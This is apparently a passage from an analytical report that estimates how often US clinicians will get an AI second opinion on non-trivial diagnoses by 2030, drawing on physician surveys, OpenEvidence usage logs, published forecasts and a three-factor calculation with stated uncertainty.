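If one visit in ten involves a non-trivial diagnosis, the researchers would need about 10,000 visits to find 1,000 such diagnoses. If clinicians had consulted AI on 250 of those diagnoses, the 95% confidence interval for the share using AI would run from about 22% to 28%. The interval would be somewhat wider after accounting for the tendency of doctors at the same hospital to behave alike.

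The estimate depends heavily on what is counted. Suppose that 100 doctors each make 30 non-trivial diagnoses a month. Of these doctors, 90% have used AI at work, but only 50% use it for diagnosis, each in about five cases a month. Together they consult it on about 250 of the 3,000 diagnoses, or 8%. If half of those consultations are general searches, only about 4% of the diagnoses get a real second opinion from AI.

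### What the surveys count

The most detailed survey is the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which reached 1,692 American physicians in January and February 2026. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, says 81% use AI in their practices, but the full report describes that figure as "awareness or use". It combines the 72% who use at least one AI application with the 9% who are unsure which ones their practice offers. The press release also says use has more than doubled from 38% in 2023. The 2023 survey had no "unsure" group, so the fair comparison is with 72%, which is slightly less than double the 2023 figure.

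Only 17% of the physicians used AI for "assistive diagnosis" (the survey's term), up from 12% in 2024. Over the same period, the share using it to summarise research and standards of care rose from 13% to 39%. For visit notes, charts or billing codes, the share was 28%.

A newer survey seems to show far more diagnostic use of AI. HealthDay's *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (2026) describes a West Health-Gallup poll of 1,007 clinicians, published in November. Among primary care doctors, 76% used AI to gather information about symptoms and conditions, and 53% had used it to review test results or images.

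Part of the gap between 17% and 76% may reflect growth during 2026, but the surveys' wording probably explains more of it. A doctor who types symptoms into a chatbot could say yes to Gallup and no to the AMA, because "assistive diagnosis" sounds like a product the practice has installed. Gathering information about a condition also includes reading about a disease that has already been diagnosed. Neither survey asked how many patients the doctors used AI for, so a doctor who used it once could count the same as one who uses it every hour.

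The broadest source outside the United States is Elsevier's survey of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries, conducted between December 2025 and February 2026. According to Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance*, 49% used an AI tool at work, and growth had levelled off after several fast years. Of those users, 34% (about 17% of all respondents) used tools designed for clinical work frequently or always, up from 22% a year earlier. Elsevier listed second opinions on complex cases among the uses for these tools but gave no separate figure for them.

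In the United States, AI use among surveyed members of Doximity, a professional network for clinicians, rose from 47% in April 2025 to 63% in January 2026, according to TechTarget's *Survey: AI uptake highest among neurologists, GI physicians*. The most common uses were literature searches (35%) and voice-based notes (29%). By November 2026, more than half of the physicians in a new Doximity survey used AI daily, according to Vaidya's *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (2026). These figures may overstate use among physicians as a whole because Doximity offers its own AI tool and surveys people who already use its website.

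| What was counted | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US clinicians who used AI for work in the past year (West Health-Gallup) | 89% | Published November 2026 |
| US physicians aware of AI in their practice or using it (AMA) | 81% | January–February 2026 |
| US physicians using at least one AI application (AMA) | 72% | January–February 2026 |
| Doctors and nurses in 118 countries using AI at work (Elsevier) | 49% | December 2025–February 2026 |
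| US physicians using AI to summarise research (AMA) | 39% | January–February 2026 |
| US physicians using AI for assistive diagnosis (AMA) | 17% | January–February 2026 |
| Non-trivial diagnoses in which AI gave a second opinion | No measurement | |

### What OpenEvidence's logs show

The logs of OpenEvidence, the service that answers clinicians' questions with references, provide better evidence on behaviour. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an analysis of these logs that Anupam Jena and colleagues published in JAMA in October 2026. The number of American physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who used the service each month rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. In 2026, about 90% of one month's users came back the next month, up from 70% in early 2024, according to TechTarget's *AI-based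 clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*.

Jena and colleagues had an LLM sort the queries by purpose. Treatment and management accounted for 33.1% of physicians' queries and diagnosis for 13.9%. Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026) reports that active physicians sent an average of 37.1 queries a month. That works out to about five diagnostic queries a month per active physician (37.1 × 0.139 = 5.2), or roughly one every four working days.

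That is the most useful number available on current use, but it covers only one product, leaving out ChatGPT and its rivals, and doesn't separate questions about a particular patient from general ones. The company supplied the data and employs three of the study's authors, though it did not fund the research.

OpenEvidence's own announcements are less reliable. Infobae's *La herramienta de IA que muchos médicos estadounidenses están utilizando* (2026) reports company figures of about 27 million consultations in April 2026 and 650,000 American physicians, or 65% of the total. The consultation figure fits the JAMA study, in which 703,265 users sent an average of 39.5 queries each in June, or about 28 million. The physician figure is too high to fit the study, which found only 556,200 physicians who had used the service at any time in two and a half years. The company may be counting other clinicians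 as physicians, or the study may have excluded some users.

In March, OpenEvidence (2026) announced a million "clinical consultations" in a single day and claimed that most practising American physicians used the service daily. If 650,000 is 65% of the country's physicians, the claim implies more than 500,000 daily users. For it to hold, nine in ten of all the physicians in the JAMA study would have to use the service every day. The company also counts every query as a consultation, including simple look-ups. According to Infobae, the company states in its legal notice that the service is not intended as a diagnostic platform.

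### The published forecasts

No published forecast appears to address the question stated above. The closest is *US primary care in 2029* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2020), a panel study. *Future Use of AI in Diagnostic Medicine* (2025) reports a survey of researchers that was run twice, and the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP is a broader forecasting survey. The other forecasts are on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events and the price serves as a probability. The two most relevant markets are *Will AI be regularly used to diagnose complex diseases by 2028?* (2024) and *Doctor malpractice for not using LLMs by 2030?*.

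| Forecast | Date | Forecasters | What they forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blease and colleagues | September 2019 to January 2020 | 13 experts in health informatics | By 2029, AI "routinely" helps US primary care doctors diagnose the most difficult cases | 5.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely) |
| *Future Use of AI in Diagnostic Medicine* | September 2020, then early 2023 | 1,410, then 2,324 researchers | AI radically changes diagnostic medicine within ten years | 68.5%, then 66.9% expected it |
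| LEAP | Second half of 2025 | 339 experts on AI, economics and policy | Share of US work hours that generative AI assists in 2030 | Median 18% |
| Manifold, complex diseases | Price in late 2025 | Number unknown | By 1 January 2028, most US practitioners use AI to diagnose patients with complex symptoms | 31% |
| Manifold, malpractice | Price in late 2025 | Apparently 6 | Before 2030, a patient successfully sues a medical professional for not using AI | 26% |

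Blease and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's median answer and may then revise their own. They invited 29 people, of whom 16 answered the first round and 13 the last two. A score of 5.62 lies between "slightly likely" and "moderately likely". It measures the panel's confidence, so it can't be converted into a percentage of diagnoses. The panel also did not define "routinely", which could mean every day in half of all practices or once a month in every practice.

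The panel answered almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, and some of its forecasts now look too cautious. Its members leaned towards expecting medical culture to make adoption slow (5.69 out of 7), though they did not reach consensus. OpenEvidence later gained 700,000 monthly users in 30 months. The panel also expected AI to leave doctors' paperwork about the same, but 75% of the physicians in Doximity's early 2026 survey reported a lighter administrative burden. The survey relies on self-report and comes from a company with products to sell, but together the two results suggest that the panel's forecast for difficult diagnoses may also have been too low.

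*Future Use of AI in Diagnostic Medicine* surveyed researchers who had published scientific papers on AI and diagnosis. Only 7.7% of those invited responded in the first wave and 4.6% in the second, and roughly one in eight respondents was a physician or clinician. People who publish on a technology are likely to expect a lot from it. "Radical change" is also too vague to check in 2030. The nearly identical results of the two waves are less informative than they seem, because the questionnaire could not change between them. It was based on literature published by 2020 and had no question about LLMs.

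The survey's results on particular tools are more useful. In the second wave, 81.6% of respondents expected AI to produce better results in X-ray diagnosis within ten years, and 77.2% expected the same for skin cancer. They were less optimistic about software that works from the text of patient records, which most second opinions on an undiagnosed illness would need. LLMs have since changed the prospects for that kind of software more than for any other.

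LEAP's 18% forecast is for the share of work hours assisted by AI across all American workers, up from about 4.1% in November 2024. Members of the public asked the same question expected 10%. Neither forecast is specific to medicine, and a share of hours can't be treated as a share of diagnoses. A doctor who sees 20 patients in ten hours and spends one minute per patient reading an AI opinion uses AI for 3% of the day but for every diagnosis. If the software only writes up the visits, AI may assist with most of the doctor's hours but none of the diagnoses.

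Manifold's market on complex diseases, which defines complex symptoms as those that take at least six months on average to diagnose, comes closest to covering non-trivial diagnoses. One commenter objected that most practitioners never see such patients, so the answer could hardly be yes. Another put the chance below 5% because regulation changes slowly. The market's creator would accept as evidence a study in a well-known journal or a statement from a major vendor of patient record systems, but such a study may not exist by 2028. Even a clear yes would show only that most practitioners use AI for some of these patients.

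The malpractice market is even weaker evidence. It has only about six traders, so one person's bet can move the price by several points. The chance is 11% by 2028 and 34% by 2035 in related markets. A patient could win such a case because a single hospital ignored its own tool, even if AI second opinions were still rare. Doctors could also consult AI about every patient without anyone winning a case.

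### Why market revenue doesn't measure use

Market projections are the most widely quoted forecasts of medical AI. *Future Use of AI in Diagnostic Medicine* cites one in which the market for AI in healthcare grows from $26.69 billion in 2024 to about $614 billion in 2034. That implies growth of 37% a year and revenue of roughly $175 billion in 2030. Most of that revenue would come from uses other than second opinions, such as drug development, billing, scheduling and note-taking.

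Even revenue from diagnostic tools alone would be a poor measure of use, because prices vary widely. A hospital that buys 10 million opinions at $2 each spends $20 million. If the price falls to five cents and use rises tenfold, it spends $5 million, a quarter as much.

Revenue and use can diverge widely at OpenEvidence, which is free for clinicians. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company expects $400 million to $500 million from advertisers this year. That income depends on what drug companies and others will pay to reach doctors, so it would rise if advertising prices rose, even if doctors asked no more questions.

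### What speeds and slows adoption

The price of the software is no longer much of an obstacle. OpenEvidence is free to American clinicians, and the model behind AI Consult in Kenya cost about four US cents per patient. The clinician's time is a larger obstacle. Two minutes on each of ten difficult cases adds up to 20 minutes a day, which a busy practice has to take from other work.

Blease and colleagues' panel thought it fairly likely (5.54 out of 7) that AI would change how insurers pay for routine clinical tasks. If an insurer paid separately for AI second opinions, doctors would request more of them. Some would do so only to collect the fee, so the measured share would overstate how often doctors compared the opinion with their own judgement.

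Integration with the patient record probably matters most. Without it, a doctor has to type a summary of the case into a separate program, and some hospital systems limit what doctors may type. Infobae reports that MaineHealth advises its doctors not to enter information that could identify a patient. In the AMA survey, 71% of physicians were concerned about privacy with AI tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools their institution provided. A built-in tool can read the record and show an opinion without waiting for a request. Clinicians at Penda had used its earlier tool, which they had to click to open, in only about 60% of visits.

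Hospitals have often adopted AI tools after their staff. NYU Langone, a large New York hospital system, formally integrated OpenEvidence when clinicians were already using it on their own, according to Avvenire. Hospitals have been slower still to write rules. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll, only 21% of physicians knew of a published policy on generative AI at their organisation, as TechTarget's *Survey: GenAI governance falling behind rapid provider adoption* reports. A lack of rules makes informal use easier but slows hospital-wide purchases.

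Evidence has had surprisingly little influence on individual doctors so far. In the AMA survey, 88% said it was important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and effectiveness, yet use has spread without a trial that clearly shows better health for patients. Evidence may matter more to hospitals, which must justify contracts and answer for results. A large trial showing a clear benefit would therefore increase the use of built-in tools more than the use of chatbots. A well-publicised death after wrong AI advice could reduce the use of both.

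Liability can slow or speed the adoption of AI second opinions. In an AMA survey, 31% of physicians ranked clear liability rules first among seven regulatory changes that would increase their trust in AI and make them more likely to adopt it, more than chose any other change. In the second wave of *Future Use of AI in Diagnostic Medicine*, ethical and regulatory issues replaced the difficulty of fitting AI into clinical practice as the main barrier. But if consulting AI became part of the standard of care, fear of being sued would encourage its use.

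Low trust doesn't seem to do much to prevent occasional use. Elsevier found that only 19% of American clinicians considered AI tools trustworthy, compared with 49% in China and 54% in Japan, but hundreds of thousands of American physicians use OpenEvidence. A doctor can consult a source they don't fully trust, as long as they check the answer. Distrust is more likely to limit arrangements in which the AI's opinion substantially influences the diagnosis. In *Backcasting the Trust Gap*, Yu argues that by 2030 a second, locally run model should check an LLM's diagnoses and attach a confidence score. This is a proposal rather than a forecast, because Yu works backwards from a desirable situation in 2040.

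Patients may be less of an obstacle than doctors suppose. In the Gallup surveys, 56% of patients were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could overrule it, but only 36% of doctors thought most of their patients would be. Retirements will also slowly raise average use, even if no clinician changes their habits. According to TechTarget's account of the JAMA study, clinicians with less than ten years in practice sent 43.4 queries a month, compared with 29.9 for those with 20 years or more.

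Europe faces another obstacle to adoption. Avvenire reports that OpenEvidence, the most popular free tool made for clinicians, withdrew from the European Union and the United Kingdom this year. The company cited the AI Act, although the Act doesn't apply in the UK. Doctors in both places can still use general chatbots.

### Working out an estimate

The share of non-trivial diagnoses with an AI second opinion is the product of three numbers:

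**availability × consultation when available × share that are real second opinions**

*Availability* is the share of non-trivial diagnoses made by clinicians who have a suitable tool and are allowed to use it. *Consultation when available* is how often those clinicians consult AI about the case, for any purpose. The last number is the share of these consultations in which the AI gives an opinion on the patient's diagnosis and the clinician sees it in time to compare it with their own.

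Two illustrations with invented inputs show how wide the range can be:

- **Slow adoption:** 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 9%
- **Fast adoption:** 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 61%

None of these six inputs is absurd, but the second result is almost seven times the first. Moderate disagreement about each input leads to a much larger one about the product, so it helps to use measured values for as many inputs as possible.

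We can use the AMA's figure, that 72% of physicians use some form of AI, as an estimate of present availability. The OpenEvidence logs show 5.2 diagnostic queries a month for each active physician. To turn that into a rate, we assume that a physician sees 300 patients a month and that one in ten has a non-trivial diagnosis, which gives 5.2 out of 30, or 17%. Jena told NBC News that about 60% of OpenEvidence searches concern decisions about treatment or diagnosis for a particular patient, according to Infobae. That figure covers all searches, but it is the best available guide to the third input. The product is 0.72 × 0.17 × 0.6, or about 7%.

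The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of 30 non-trivial diagnoses a month. With 15 it would be 15%, and with 60 it would be less than 4%. The calculation also leaves out other AI tools. According to OpenEvidence (2026), physicians with a free choice of tools in Wu and colleagues' trial used its service in 22.3% of their responses and all other external AI tools in 19.8%. If ordinary doctors divide their use in the same way, counting the other tools would nearly double the estimate, to about 14%. But many of the 72% use AI only for notes or letters, which would lower it. The present share is probably between 5% and 15%.

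Evidence already described can supply most of the formula's inputs for 2030, but all of it measures something slightly different from those inputs.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.95 | AMA's 72% who use AI now; Gallup's 89% who used it in the past year; assumption |
| Consultation when available | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.70 | OpenEvidence logs and 30 cases a month; free choice of tool in Wu and colleagues' trial; share who consulted GPT-4o in Qazi and colleagues' trial |
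| Real second opinions | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 51.9% of physicians' OpenEvidence queries concern clinical decisions; Jena's 60%; assumption |
| **Result** | **6%** | **23%** | **53%** | |

The consultation rate is the weakest of the central inputs. It is the sum of 22.3% and 19.8%, which is correct only if no physician used both kinds of tool for the same response. It also assumes that by 2030 ordinary doctors will consult AI about ordinary non-trivial cases as often as the trial's volunteers did in 2026 about requests for specialist advice. That seems reasonable given how fast use has grown, but it would be too optimistic if growth in the United States levelled off, as Elsevier found it had worldwide.

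The three inputs are unlikely to all end up at their low values or all at their high ones. But they aren't independent, because a tool built into the record would raise all three. A fair estimate of the share in 2030 is around 23%, with about an 80% chance that it falls between 10% and 45%. That probability is a judgement and wasn't calculated with a formula.

More frequent use of today's chatbots by doctors would not be enough for a majority of non-trivial diagnoses to get an AI second opinion. Even if availability were 0.95 and 60% of consultations were real second opinions, doctors would have to consult AI in 88% of the cases where it was available to reach 50%. That could realistically happen only if the software offered its opinion automatically. The estimate for Europe should be lower, at 15% if availability there reaches only 0.6 and the other central inputs stay the same.

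### Observations in 2027 and 2028 that should change the estimate

The AMA's next survey could provide the first test of the central estimate. Among physicians who considered assistive diagnosis relevant to their practice, 45% were already using it or expected to start by the end of 2026. They are only part of the sample, so the share of all physicians using it should be below 45% even if everyone followed through. But if the next survey still finds only about 20% of all physicians using AI for diagnosis, far fewer will have started than expected to, and the central estimate should fall towards 15%. A figure above 35% by 2028 would be a reason to raise it.

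A repeat of the JAMA study would be more informative, because it counts queries instead of people. OpenEvidence received more than 42 million questions in October 2026, according to Avvenire. That is about 50% more than in June, if the two counts are comparable. The forecast depends on how many of the new questions concern diagnosis. If active physicians still asked about five diagnostic questions a month in 2028, and did not make up for the low number with other tools, the central calculation would give 0.90 × 0.17 × 0.6, or 9%. If they asked 15, the consultation rate would be 50% from OpenEvidence alone, and the result would be 27%.

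The largest change would come from the companies that sell patient record systems. Suppose that by the end of 2028 automatic second opinions cover half of all non-trivial diagnoses at places where a tool is available. Suppose also that clinicians read 80% of them and that 80% of those qualify as real second opinions. With the central inputs for the other half, the estimate becomes:

**0.90 × (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.42 × 0.6) = 40%**

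Announcing such a feature would justify only a small part of this increase, because hospitals still have to switch it on and clinicians have to read its output. The unresolved red warnings in Kenya show that clinicians may not do so.

| Observation by the end of 2028 | Effect on the estimate for 2030 |
|---|---|
| A large trial shows that patients do better when clinicians have AI second opinions | Up, mainly through hospital purchases |
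| A major American insurer pays for AI second opinions or requires them | Up sharply, but check whether clinicians read them |
| A patient wins a case because a doctor did not consult AI | Up moderately, and more if professional guidelines change as well |
| Several large hospital systems withdraw a diagnostic tool after patients are harmed | Down, with the size depending on whether doctors also stop using chatbots |
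| OpenEvidence or a similar free tool returns to Europe once the AI Act's rules for medical devices apply in August 2028 | Up for Europe, no change for the United States |

Even a small direct count would be more informative than any of these signs. A few hospitals could select 300 non-trivial diagnoses in 2027 and ask each clinician the same day whether they had seen an AI opinion about the patient. If 30 said yes, the estimated share would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 14%. The hospitals would not represent the whole country, but the count would remove the need to guess how many non-trivial diagnoses a doctor makes in a month, which is now the largest source of uncertainty about present use.
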